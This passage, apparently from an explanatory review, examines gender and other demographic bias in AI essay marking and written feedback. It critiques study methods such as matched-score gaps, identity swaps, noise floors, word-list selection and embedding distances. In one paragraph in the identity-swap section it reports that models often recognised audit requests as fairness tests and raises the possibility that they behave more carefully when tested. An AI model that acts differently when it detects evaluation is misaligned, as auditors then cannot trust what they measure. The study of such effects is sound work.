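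On one of the nine topics, seeking several people's opinions, the conventional scorer had by far its largest gaps, up to 0.62, and GPT-4o-mini's gaps reached 0.25. These figures are probably meaningless, because they may rest on very few essays. Kwako and Ormerod's test set has just seven on that topic, and both they and Plasencia-Calaña used published splits of the corpus. GPT-4o-mini's largest gap was 0.33, for a score of 1 on distance learning, but that figure is also unreliable because very low scores are rare.

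On the other eight topics, for scores of 2, 3 and 4, GPT-4o-mini's gender gap ranged from 0.01 to 0.15 and averaged about 0.07, compared with about 0.04 for the conventional scorer. GPT-4o-mini had the larger gap in 18 of the 24 comparisons, even though it was never trained on these human scores and so could not have copied the markers' biases directly.

An average gap of 0.07 is less serious than it sounds, because the measure ignores direction and chance alone will push it above zero. If 120 girls and 120 boys had earned a certain score, and a fair marker gave it to about half of them, the share of girls who received it would typically differ from the share of boys by about 0.05. Plasencia-Calaña gives no margins of error and does not show which gender gained. GPT-4o-mini may have treated girls and boys slightly differently, but these figures can't establish that.

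GPT-4o-mini's gap for a score of 6 was exactly zero on every topic, probably because it gave hardly anyone a 6. A marker that never gives the top score satisfies equalized odds for that score, but students who earned it still lose out.

Huang and Wilson tested GPT-4o and two newer chatbot models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, on 541 essays by third and fourth graders. They compared English learners with other students, but not girls with boys. After accounting for the human score, being an English learner explained a further 0.9 to 1.6 percent of the variation in the chatbots' errors on the total score, which was statistically significant for all three models.

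PEG, an older commercial scorer in the same study, showed the reverse. It was significantly less accurate for English learners overall, but the difference was not significant after accounting for the human score. A school would therefore prefer the chatbots if it ran only the overall test, but PEG if it ran only the test that accounts for the human score. The two tests could also give conflicting results for gender.

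The chatbot results by gender therefore come from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both released in 2024. None of these studies tested a chatbot released in 2026. Newer models could easily produce different results, since much of what is odd about GPT-4o's scores comes from its tendency to avoid high marks. A model that used the whole scale might score strong writers, and therefore girls and Asian American students, quite differently.

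### The trouble with human scores as the standard

All these measures rely on a human score, which is one or two people's judgement and can be wrong by chance or through bias.

Chance errors in marking can create a gap between girls and boys with matched scores even when no marker is biased. Some essays that got a 4 would have got a 3 from most markers, and others would have got a higher score. Boys average lower than girls in this corpus, so a boy's 4 is slightly more likely to be an essay that most markers would have given a 3. An unbiased second marker would therefore, on average, score the girls who got a 4 slightly higher than the boys who did.

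To estimate the size of this effect, multiply the share of the variation in human scores that comes from chance by the difference between the groups' averages. Zhang and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.75 between the two human markers of PERSUADE essays, which implies that about a quarter of the variation in one marker's scores is chance. Girls average 0.23 points more than boys, so the effect is just under 0.06 points. The public corpus gives one score per essay. If that score combines both markers' judgements, chance accounts for only about a seventh of the variation, and the effect is about 0.03 points.

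XLNet's gender gap was 0.05 to 0.07 of a point, so chance in the human scores could explain between half and all of it. The same calculation gives 0.04 to 0.08 of a point for the gap between White and Black students, again close to what Kwako and Ormerod found. But this kind of chance can only lead a scorer to widen an existing difference, not reverse it, so it can't explain the result for Asian American students. XLNet scored them 0.07 of a standard deviation above White students with the same human scores, although human markers had scored them slightly lower on average.

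Researchers can reduce the problem by having more people mark each essay. Wilkens and colleagues have a set of 961 French essays, each scored by at least nine people. If those markers agreed about as well as PERSUADE's, averaging nine scores would cut the false gap from 0.06 to less than 0.01. In the ETS study, Johnson and Zhang instead adjusted their figures for the randomness of human ratings.

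A second human marker can also serve as a control. If one person's scores show a gap between groups of students when compared with another person's, a gap of the same size in an AI's scores should not be blamed on the AI. Huang and Wilson had a second person score 57 of their essays. For the development of ideas, that person's conditional score difference for English learners was 0.064, several times larger than any chatbot's. The difference was not statistically significant with so few essays, but it shows how large a gap can appear between two trained people.

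Matching is even less reliable when the human scores are coarse, as *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) shows. Gayed used a version of Gemma 3, an open Google model, fine-tuned on 480 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The model scored 12,100 other TOEFL essays by writers with 11 different first languages. Human markers' scores for those essays are public only as low, medium or high bands.

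Within the same band, speakers of European languages scored 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on a 0-to-5 scale than speakers of Chinese, Japanese or Korean. That is about four or five times XLNet's gender gap. Gemma 3 also placed 52 percent of low-band essays by speakers of European languages in a higher band, but only 34 percent of those by speakers of East Asian languages.

Gayed ruled out the explanation that the model favoured language groups that had written more of its training essays. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost the same number, 56 and 52, yet the model scored Korean speakers low for their band and Spanish speakers high.

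Two explanations remain. The model may be reacting to habits of organisation or phrasing that come from a writer's first language and that the scoring guide does not penalise. Or the European essays may be better than others in the same band, because each band covers a wide range of quality. Human markers put 61 percent of German speakers' essays in the high band and 17 percent of Japanese speakers', so German speakers' essays may well be nearer the top of any given band. The gender studies matched students on six scores instead of three bands, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

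Finer scores and more markers would not help show whether an AI marker is biased if the human markers share a bias. For example, human markers might score girls 0.23 points above boys, while an AI marker scores them 0.29 above. If girls' essays are 0.23 points better, the AI has added a bias. If they are 0.29 better, the human markers scored girls slightly too low and the AI has corrected this. If they are only 0.10 better, the human markers favoured girls and the AI favours them more. The matched score gap would be the same in all three cases. Some studies have found gender bias in teachers' grades, so the second and third cases are real possibilities.

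Essay length shows why a gap between AI and human scores can be hard to interpret. Girls' essays in PERSUADE average 432 words and boys' 404, so a scorer that rewards length more than people do will widen the girls' lead. If the extra words develop the argument, the scorer may be crediting good work that tired markers skimmed, but if they are padding, it is rewarding a habit more common among girls. Kwako and Ormerod call for research on whether the features behind a gap are part of what the test is meant to measure, because the right correction depends on the answer.

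Until someone settles that, closing the gap is not always an improvement. If a company adjusted its scorer until girls and boys with the same human score got the same AI score, the scorer would copy any gender bias its human markers have.

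## Does a model mark differently when it can tell who the student is?

In one study, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could seldom tell a student's gender from an essay, and when it could, its scoring errors were about the same for girls and boys. Experiments that change a student's identity and compare the marks would give stronger evidence, but most have varied race, social class or writing style. One that included gender changed several other traits at the same time.

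A model could infer a student's gender without that affecting the score. For example, it could infer that a writer is a girl because she mentions the girls' softball team, and still give her the mark it would have given a boy.

### Guessing gender from an essay

Yang and colleagues submitted each essay to GPT-4o in three separate sessions: one to guess the writer's gender, one to guess whether the writer was a native English speaker, and one to score the essay. Using separate sessions prevented a guess from influencing the score by appearing earlier in the conversation. However, GPT-4o may infer more about the writer when asked than it does while scoring.

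GPT-4o answered "uncertain" about the writer's gender for 92 percent of essays. It guessed for 4 to 13 percent of essays, depending on the topic, and 86 to 96 percent of those guesses were right. It correctly identified the gender of about 7 percent of all the writers, or roughly 410 students.

GPT-4o guessed a writer's first language much more readily. It gave an answer for about 99 percent of essays and was right for 82 percent of those. Always answering "native" would have been right more often, because 90 percent of the writers were native speakers. GPT-4o did better than this on one topic, distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native. It was right 86 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for always answering "native".

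Yang and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much GPT-4o's scoring error on each essay depended on the student's gender, whether GPT-4o had guessed that gender correctly, and the interaction between the two. The interaction matters most here because it measures whether a correct guess changes the error by a different amount for boys than for girls.

Over all six topics, the gender term was -0.031 points and the interaction was 0.036, on a scale of 1 to 6. Neither was statistically significant. Adding up the terms gives the average error for each group:

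| Average scoring error, in points | GPT-4o did not identify the trait | GPT-4o identified the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Girls | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Boys | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Native speakers | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.37 | 0.71 |

GPT-4o's errors differed by about 0.3 points between essays where it had identified the writer's gender and essays where it had not, but this difference was nearly the same for girls and boys. The difference may arise because essays that reveal the writer's gender tend to be more personal, and GPT-4o and the human markers value personal material differently.

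The interaction was statistically significant on two topics, cell phones at school and community service, at about 0.40 points on each. Yang and colleagues interpret this to mean that errors were larger for boys whom GPT-4o had identified as boys. But GPT-4o had correctly identified only about 30 writers on the first topic and 45 on the second. The regression gives small groups extra weight to balance them against large ones, and the reported margins of error are about as narrow as they would be if GPT-4o had identified half the writers. If the margins reflected the actual numbers, probably neither result would be significant.

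The paper also does not specify whether a positive or a negative error means that GPT-4o was too generous. So even if the two results are real, they do not show whether boys gained or lost marks.

The small number of identified writers also weakens the reassuring overall result, because a difference of 0.1 or even 0.2 points between identified girls and identified boys could have gone unnoticed. But GPT-4o identified so few students that even a 0.2-point difference would change the average gap between all girls and all boys by less than 0.02 points.

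First language was much more strongly associated with the errors. The average error differed by 0.42 points between native and non-native speakers when GPT-4o had guessed the writer's background correctly, and by 0.08 points when it had not. The interaction between first language and a correct guess, 0.50 points, was statistically significant overall, but it was in the opposite direction on one topic. Two-thirds of the non-native speakers' essays were about distance learning.

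This still doesn't show that GPT-4o's scores changed because it classified the writer as a non-native speaker. The writers it correctly identified as non-native were probably those with the most visible language errors. GPT-4o may weigh such errors differently from human markers, regardless of who makes them. To separate these explanations, researchers need to change the student's identity while keeping the essay the same.

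### Same essay, different student

An identity swap tests this by having the model grade the same essays with the student labelled "female" and then "male". The average difference in scores over many essays is the effect of the label.

Swapping the label on the same essay requires far fewer essays than comparing the work of different students. Suppose a model gives an essay 0.06 points more when the label is "female", which is about the size of XLNet's gap, and two marks for the same essay typically differ by half a point by chance. A swap on about 540 essays would have a four in five chance of detecting the effect. Comparing essays by different girls and boys, with a standard deviation of one point in their scores, would take about 4,400 essays from each group to have the same chance.

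Adding a third version with no label shows whether one group gains or the other loses. Melissa Warr, Nicole Oster and Roger Isaac included one in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), an early experiment on ChatGPT 3.5. According to *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), they submitted identical passages of student writing with descriptions of imaginary eighth-graders who differed in race, social class and type of school. Students labelled Black and White did not get significantly different scores, but stating a student's race raised the score above the unlabelled version. Comparing only the two labels would have missed this effect.

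ChatGPT gave lower scores to students described as having low incomes or attending public schools than to those described as affluent and attending elite private schools, according to Mishra (2023), in *BAIS*. Warr and colleagues treat these descriptions as indirect signs of race and conclude that the model has an implicit racial bias. A simpler reading is that it favoured wealthier students. Warr and colleagues did not test gender.

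The conference paper *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment* did include it. In May 2025, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored texts that 652 adolescents aged 13 to 16 had written about personal growth. Each model scored every text out of 100 in four ways: alone, with information about the student, with a rubric, and with both.

Adding the student information raised scores by 2.2 points on average. Transgender and gender-diverse students gained 2.2 points, while scores for male and nonbinary students did not change significantly. White, Hispanic and mixed-race students also gained, but scores for Black and Asian students did not change significantly. The paper suggests that newer models may overcorrect for bias by marking more leniently when given information about the student.

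This is weak evidence about how the models treat girls compared with boys. About 88 percent of the students were assigned female at birth, leaving only about 75 who were assigned male, and a change of a point or two is easy to miss in so small a group. The information about each student also combined gender with race, sexuality, religion and social class, and the researchers had invented the last two. The models were never given the same text twice with only the student's gender changed.

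The rubric had a larger effect than the student's identity, lowering scores by 3.0 points when it was added without student information. When the models had both, scores did not differ significantly from those for the text alone. A teacher's choice of prompt may therefore affect the mark more than any student information the prompt includes.

### Clues inside the work

Researchers have also changed details in the work itself, which is closer to what happens when a teacher removes only the student's name. Mishra and colleagues did this with their "rap" and "classical" passages. Of their five models, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the largest gap, at 2.2 points out of 100, but it was not statistically significant because that model's marks varied more from run to run. The gap was 1.2 points for GPT-4o, 0.4 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude Opus.

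All five models favoured the same version, which would happen about one time in sixteen even if there were no real effect. Each average comes from a single passage, so even a firm result would apply only to that passage. The test did not vary gender.

*Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a paper presented in April 2026, applied the idea to mathematics. Eight models each graded two versions of the same six answers, 30 times per version, for 480 gradings in all. One version mentioned Whole Foods, a Tesla and violin recitals to suggest a wealthy family, while the other mentioned Dollar General, a pickup truck and quinceañeras. Four of the six answers were correct in both, so each version should have scored 67 percent.

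Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the Dollar General version 10.2 points lower than the other version, and GPT-4 Turbo scored it 2.1 points lower. GPT-4o mini scored it 1.0 point higher, which was not significant. The other five models showed no bias, but only because they missed the two wrong answers and gave both versions full marks every time.

The average gap across all eight models was 1.4 points and statistically significant, but without Gemini 2.0 Flash it would have been about 0.2. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

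The cues also mix class with other traits. A quinceañera celebrates a girl's fifteenth birthday in Latin American communities, so it suggests ethnicity and perhaps gender as well, though the study did not set out to test gender. The published example has another flaw: the Whole Foods answer ends in "$23.03" and the Dollar General answer in "$23.0". That may be only a typo in the abstract, but if the models received it too, a lower mark for the Dollar General version would be justified.

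Writing style is another possible clue to who the student is. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 correct answers, split equally between mathematics, programming and essays. They rewrote each one in three ways, adding grammar errors, informal language or phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, graded every version from 1 to 10, with instructions to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, style or informal English.

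The models marked down the rewritten essays anyway:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | -1.90 | -1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | -1.35 | -0.90 |
| Grammar errors | -0.60 | -0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, only one of the twelve penalties was statistically significant. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that bias grows as marking becomes more subjective. That is plausible, but both models gave nearly full marks to most of the mathematics, which left little room for a penalty to appear.

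It is also hard to rewrite an essay in slang and keep its content exactly the same, since tone can weaken an argument. Jadhav and colleagues set one human score for each question and did not have people mark the rewritten versions separately. Human markers might have taken off points too, even if told to ignore style.

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, found that a newer system was much less sensitive to writing quality. They work at Acuity Insights, a company that tests students' teamwork and judgement through short written answers. In their system, GPT-5-generation models identify particular behaviours in an answer, such as a plan for resolving a conflict, and a statistical formula turns these into a score. Randomly altering 30 percent of the characters in 545 answers lowered the average score only from 3.11 to 2.98 on a 5-point scale.

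Random typing errors are different from slang, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. Newer models may be better at ignoring surface errors, or it may help to ask a model for specific behaviours instead of an overall mark. Walsh and Ivan did not compare the two explanations.

Neither study tested gender. A penalty for informal language would create a gender gap only if girls or boys used more of it. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026) offers a closer parallel. It reports that AI reviewers treat code differently depending on the style of the accompanying prompt or the persona of its author. It warns that deleting gender labels may not be enough, because several features of style can carry the same information. Du and colleagues also found that swapping gendered words changed the comments they collected, but they did not examine scores.

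### How an identity swap can mislead

A model's marks vary from run to run. A "temperature" setting controls how much randomness goes into the answer, but setting it to zero does not remove all variation. A difference between a "female" run and a "male" run may therefore have nothing to do with gender.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) call this background variation the noise floor. They cite a test in which an AI agent making clinical decisions changed its answer in 8.7 percent of repeated runs with identical prompts. An auditor can measure the noise floor in marking by submitting each essay twice with the same label. If the mark changes in 9 percent of those pairs and in 10 percent of pairs with different labels, the label has had very little effect.

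A test for gender bias needs many essays, not just many runs of the same prompt. Fifty runs on one passage measure the effect precisely for that passage only, and it may contain a detail that fits one gender label better. For example, a model might react oddly to "the student is male" above an essay whose writer mentions being captain of the girls' team. Swapping the labels on several hundred essays would show whether the effect is general.

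Each run also needs a separate conversation. Warr and colleagues found that ChatGPT's scores depended on the order in which they described the students. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found that earlier gradings in a conversation affected later ones in advanced software engineering courses, and recommends a fresh session for every submission. It leaves gender to future work. If a teacher pastes thirty essays into one chat, a student's mark may also depend partly on whose essay came before.

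Names are a more natural cue than labels, but they can also suggest ethnicity, class and whether a student's family comes from abroad. If a researcher compares one girl's name with one boy's, any of these could explain a difference in marks. In *Computer says 'no'* (2023), an audit in which ChatGPT rated job applicants, scores varied much more between names of the same ethnicity and gender than between groups. A sound test therefore needs several names for each gender, with similar social associations.

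Using a label avoids that problem but may produce a different answer. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, past conversations and explicit descriptions as signs of who a user was. Young and Matthews report that cues for the same group changed the models' responses in only partly overlapping ways and could reverse the direction of the apparent bias. A product could therefore pass a bias test that uses the word "female" and still fail one that uses the name Emily.

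Testing many models and groups also creates false positives. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, each comparison has a 5 percent chance of a positive result when no effect exists. The rap and classical test covered five models, and five independent comparisons have a 23 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when they make more comparisons. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in the larger of their two studies of patients' race and sex, and none remained significant after correction.

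### Larger tests outside marking

The best-known test of names is a 2024 study in which OpenAI sent ChatGPT identical requests under user names associated with different genders and ethnic groups. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us*, the overall quality of the answers stayed the same, but stories for users with female-sounding names had more female main characters and more emotional content. The Decoder describes the influence of names as very small and limited to older models or ones without safety training.

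In the study, which did not concern grading, OpenAI varied the name of the person using ChatGPT. When a teacher marks with ChatGPT, the user is the teacher, and the student's name appears only in the pasted work, so the study is less relevant to grading than it might seem.

In a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, Rozado (2026) had models choose between candidates for promotions, university places and loans, then swapped the gender labels on the same profiles. Most models chose women slightly more often. Removing the gender field reduced the difference but did not eliminate it, probably because the candidates' names still revealed their gender. When being chosen was bad for the candidate, as in layoffs, the models chose men and women almost equally often.

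Rozado's models chose between people, whereas an AI marker usually rates one piece of work at a time, a difference that could matter. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, argue that models can pass direct tests of bias and still link social groups with stereotypes, and side-by-side comparisons can expose links that separate ratings miss. Lukk's (2026) audit of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them individually but penalised some of them when ranking them.

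Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether that reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, using 40 names that signalled race and gender. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran chose their main test before collecting the data, which prevents researchers from picking the analysis with the most striking result.

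None of Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 of a place in the rankings, at least as much as any demographic effect measured there. Vohra and Ravikiran did not test grading, but a teacher who asks a chatbot to rank a class or pick the best essay for a prize could see the same advantage for whoever is listed first.

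One of their checks also shows how easily an audit can produce a false finding of bias. When they reworded the instructions for some of the hiring tests, applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower because those names happened to be on weaker applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01. The same mistake could occur in a marking audit that put girls' names on one set of essays and boys' names on another.

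Models may also detect when they are being tested. The models ranked four copies of one application equally when only the names differed. When they were asked what such a request was for, 89 percent of their answers described it as a test of fairness or bias. An identity swap in marking is harder to detect if each conversation contains only one version of the essay, but an unusual sentence about the student's gender could still reveal it. If models behave more carefully when they detect a test, the swap will underestimate the bias in ordinary use.

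A finding of no bias is useful only if the test could have detected bias. Vohra and Ravikiran checked theirs by adding artificial biases of known size to their triage rankings and trying to measure them. They measured a bias of half a place as 0.48 places, but could not reliably distinguish a bias of a tenth of a place from zero. An auditor of marking could do the same by subtracting 0.06 points from every score labelled "male" and checking whether the analysis detects the difference.

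## How written feedback changes with the student's gender

Language models write slightly warmer and more personal comments when the prompt describes the student as female, and slightly more about evidence and reasoning when it describes the student as male. In the main experiment, the difference was about two words in every 200. It is less clear whether girls get worse advice, because the two most detailed studies did not count how many useful suggestions each student received, and their findings conflict on whether the advice to girls was gentler or more controlling.

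Comparing only marks can miss differences like these. In *Wenn das Geschlecht (k)eine Rolle spielt*, Kraus, Zivkovic and Mayer (2026) had GPT-4.5 grade five university seminar papers under the names of 1,000 invented students, half addressed as "Herr" and half as "Frau". About 96 percent of the grades were a 2, on a scale where 1 is the best, and the averages for men and women (1.98 and 1.96) did not differ significantly. GPT-4.5 gave a 3 only six times, always to men, but six grades on five papers are too few to support a conclusion. The comments it wrote with each grade could have varied much more than the grades did, but Kraus and colleagues did not analyse their wording in depth.

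### The words girls see more often

Tan and colleagues did compare the wording of the feedback. They added one sentence about the student to their feedback prompt, such as "The student is female" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class". They used twelve such descriptions and a version with none, so each of the 600 essays went to each of the four models 13 times, producing 31,200 sets of comments. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two open models from Meta, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B.

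The researchers used log-odds ratios to find the words that set one group of comments apart from another. The odds of a word are its count divided by the combined count of all other words. Suppose "love" appears 60 times in 100,000 words of comments to girls and 30 times in 100,000 words of comments to boys. The odds for girls are about twice the odds for boys, so the log-odds ratio is about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Dividing this by its standard error, which is roughly √(1/60 + 1/30) = 0.22, gives a z-score of 3.1. Chance alone produces a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction only about one time in twenty. If the counts were 6 and 3, the ratio would still be about 2, but the z-score would be only 1.0.

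The full method also adds some imaginary occurrences to both counts, in proportion to how common the word is across all the comments. This pulls the ratios of rare words towards "no difference", so that a word used only a few times can't top the list by chance.

Tan and colleagues ran this comparison separately for each model and kept words that appeared at least 30 times and had a z-score beyond 1.96. They removed very common words and words about the essay topics, merged near-synonyms, and kept only words that stood out in more than one model. The 20 strongest words on each side, sorted roughly by what they do in a comment, are:

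| | More common for "female" | More common for "male" |
|---|---|---|
| Addressing the student | I, we, our, you | |
| Praise and feeling | love, wonderful, appreciate, feel | good, interesting |
| Values | respectful, responsibility, mindful, empathy, importance, individual | |
| Making a suggestion | consider, may | try |
| Argument and evidence | opinion | specific, why, explain, providing, example, point, support, claim, detail, data, statement, contradict |
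| Task and style | instead, relatable, tone | article, prompt, proofread, informal, audience |

Llama 3.1 8B's feedback to one student labelled female included "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" Feedback from GPT-3.5 Turbo suggested that another write about how community service benefits "girls like us", wording that implies the model is also a girl. GPT-4o's feedback to a student labelled male included "Try providing additional evidence or examples from the article to support this claim."

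An illustration for the Education Week article *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026) puts the comment about confidence next to GPT-4o's request for evidence. This makes the contrast look starker than it is, because the two comments come from different models and Tan and colleagues chose examples that contained the most typical words.

### Praise instead of criticism?

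Tan and colleagues conclude that girls received more praise and less constructive criticism than boys, which would be both positive feedback bias and feedback withholding. Their word lists support the claim about praise better than the claim about criticism. "Love" and "wonderful" are stronger praise than "good" and "interesting", but the evidence about criticism is indirect because the method measures each word's share of the text, not how many problems in the student's work the feedback covers.

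Extra praise lowers the share of words about everything else. If 10 words of a 100-word comment are about evidence and the model only adds a five-word compliment, the share of evidence words falls from 10 to about 9.5 percent, although the student has lost no advice. To show that the model withholds advice, a study would have to take an essay with known faults, for example three unsupported claims, and count how many of them the model mentions under each gender label.

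It is also debatable which gender the models treated as more able. *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback* (Tan, 2026) describes the comments to boys as treating the writer as "someone capable of handling critique". Yet six of the words typical of comments to boys are also typical of comments to students described as low achievers: "try", "good", "explain", "proofread", "support" and "provide" or "providing". Only one word typical of comments to girls, "instead", is also typical of comments to those students.

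"Consider" is the most distinctive word in comments to both girls and high achievers. Tan and colleagues interpret it as a sign of respect for high achievers, since it leaves the decision to the writer. By the same reasoning, girls were getting feedback suited to strong writers. But comments to girls also share "love", "we", "our" and "you" with comments to students described as unmotivated. An assumption that girls are less capable would not, by itself, explain this mix of words.

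### How large the difference is

To measure these shifts, Tan and colleagues calculated what percentage of the words in a set of comments came from a group's list of 20 typical words. They left very common words and topic words out of the count. They used a regression to estimate how much each description changed that percentage, holding constant the essay's human score, the real student's characteristics, the topic and the model.

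With no description, 6.079 percent of the counted words were on the female list. Labelling the student female raised this by 0.575 percentage points, and labelling the student male lowered it by 0.351. Both changes are several times their standard error of 0.089. Gender still had the smallest effect of the eight traits:

| Description | Share of its typical words with no description (%) | Change when the prompt includes it (points) | Change with the contrasting description (points) |
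|---|---|---|---|
| Unmotivated | 5.80 | +4.26 | +0.96 (motivated) |
| English learner | 4.91 | +3.83 | |
| Learning disability | 3.26 | +3.33 | |
| Low achievement | 10.61 | +2.37 | -4.25 (high achievement) |
| Hispanic | 1.71 | +2.01 | +0.31 (White) |
| Black | 1.04 | +1.87 | +0.35 (White) |
| Asian | 2.45 | +1.44 | +0.32 (White) |
| Female | 6.08 | +0.58 | -0.35 (male) |

The label "Black" nearly tripled the share of its typical words, "learning disability" doubled it, and "female" raised it by less than a tenth. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because each has its own word list, and the female list includes everyday words such as "you" and "consider" that a model will use for anyone. But the gap is wide enough that gender is very probably the weakest of these cues.

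In comments with 200 counted words, about 13 would be from the female list if the student is labelled female, and between 11 and 12 if the student is labelled male. Few teachers would notice that difference in one student's comments, and The Hechinger Report likewise says the study's patterns show up only across hundreds of essays. An average difference of two words in 200 could mean that every girl's comments are slightly warmer, or that most are unchanged and a few contain something like "girls like us". A parent would probably object more to the second.

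### Choosing and measuring words on the same comments

These figures make the effect look larger than it is, because Tan and colleagues picked the 20 words for being unusually common in the comments to girls and then measured how common they were in those same comments.

Suppose a model is equally likely to use "wonderful" for girls and boys, and uses it about 100 times in each set of comments. About one in forty such words will, by chance, appear at least 28 more times in the girls' comments than in the boys'. The selection step picks out those words, and the measuring step then counts the chance difference as an effect of gender.

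Chance probably can't explain most of the list, because a word had to stand out in at least two of the four models. If gender had no effect and chance results were independent across models, about one word in 280 would qualify on the girls' side. With 1,000 words common enough to test, that would be three or four words, far fewer than 20. The true number of chance results may be higher, because a model that writes "empathy" once in a comment tends to repeat it, and the calculation counts each use as separate evidence. So a real difference very likely exists, but 0.575 overestimates it.

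Tan and colleagues made separate word lists for the community service and Mars essays, which allows a rough check of whether the words depend on the essay topic. The lists for gender and race overlapped by only 24 to 38 percent, compared with 63 to 72 percent for achievement, motivation and learning needs. Tan and colleagues found many near-synonyms among the words that didn't match. Still, words like "responsibility" and "empathy" suit an essay about volunteering much better than one about a rock formation, so some of the apparently general pattern in feedback to girls may depend on the assignment. A better test would choose the words using half of the essays and measure them on the other half.

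The selection problem matters less for one prediction of their theory, which is that if models treat boys as the norm, comments with no label should resemble the comments to boys. The unlabelled comments were somewhat closer to the boys' comments (0.351 points away) than to the girls' (0.575), and selection should have increased both distances about equally. But the standard errors are large enough that the difference between the two distances could easily be chance.

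### Names have a weaker effect

Tan and colleagues also replaced the labels with student names such as Emily, Juan and Lakisha. They measured the new comments with their existing word lists, which avoids the selection problem. The effects were weaker and often hard to tell from noise.

When a student's name was not male, the models used slightly more of the words typical of comments to unmotivated students and students with learning disabilities, such as "try", "let's", "easier" and "start". If this pattern holds up, it would be more worrying than extra warmth. But names that were not White had the same effect, so the models may have been reacting to something other than gender.

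Most teachers who paste in an essay with a name on it are therefore likely to see a smaller shift in feedback than in the headline results. The results with gender labels are a better guide to what could happen when a school database automatically passes a student's gender to the model.

### Measuring how far apart two comments are

Du and colleagues used a method that doesn't depend on picking words. They changed the signs of gender in two places and tested only whether the comments changed too.

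The researchers swapped gendered words in the essays using a list of 192 pairs, such as "he" and "she". They changed male words to female ones in 300 essays and female words to male ones in the other 300. In a separate experiment, they left all 600 essays unchanged and varied the prompt, which introduced the writer as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school.

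They then converted each comment into a text embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that a separate OpenAI model calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine distance between two lists *a* and *b* is:

1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Suppose each comment's list had two numbers instead of 3,072, and the lists for two comments were (1, 2) and (2, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. Each list has a length of √5, so the fraction is 4/5 and the distance is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. The distance is 0 for lists that point in the same direction and 1 for lists at right angles.

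A model's comments differ a little every time it runs, so a distance above zero doesn't by itself show that gender affected them. Du and colleagues therefore used a permutation test. If the change in gender had no effect, comments on the original and altered essays should be interchangeable. They pooled the comments, split them at random into two new groups, measured the average distance between the groups and repeated this 5,000 times. If the actual distance is well outside the range of these random results, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

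They expressed the size of each change as Cohen's d, which compares a difference with the spread of the data. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Model | Male words changed to female | John (boys' school) vs Emily (girls' school) | John vs Alex (mixed school) | Emily vs Alex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
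| Llama 3 8B | 0.27 | 1.19 | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Changing male words to female words had a statistically significant effect in every model. The reverse swap had no significant effect, with every effect size (d) within 0.03 of zero. The prompt's description of the student mattered most for Llama 3 8B.

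Du and colleagues treat the swap result as proof that gender bias is embedded in the models. They suggest that DeepSeek's and Google's models have guardrails that work on stated gender but not on subtler cues. They also repeated the analysis with Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two lists, and present the matching results as a sign of robustness. This adds little, because OpenAI's embeddings all have a length of 1, so either distance can be calculated from the other.

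### Why the comments may have moved

The distance between comments shows that they changed, but not whether the change helped or hurt anyone. A comment can differ because it is harsher, is longer, or mentions a different person.

The last possibility is a serious problem for the swap experiment, because feedback repeats words from the essay. One assignment is about the Seagoing Cowboys, which the swap changed to "Seagoing Cowgirls". GPT-4o mini then told the student, "I can see that you're passionate about the Seagoing Cowgirls". An embedding of that sentence will differ from one about cowboys even if the advice is identical. Shuffling can't remove the effect of a word that appears almost entirely in one group, although Du and colleagues argue that their shuffling allows for quoted text because it draws on all the essays. They could have replaced the gendered words in the comments with neutral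 ones before calculating the embeddings.

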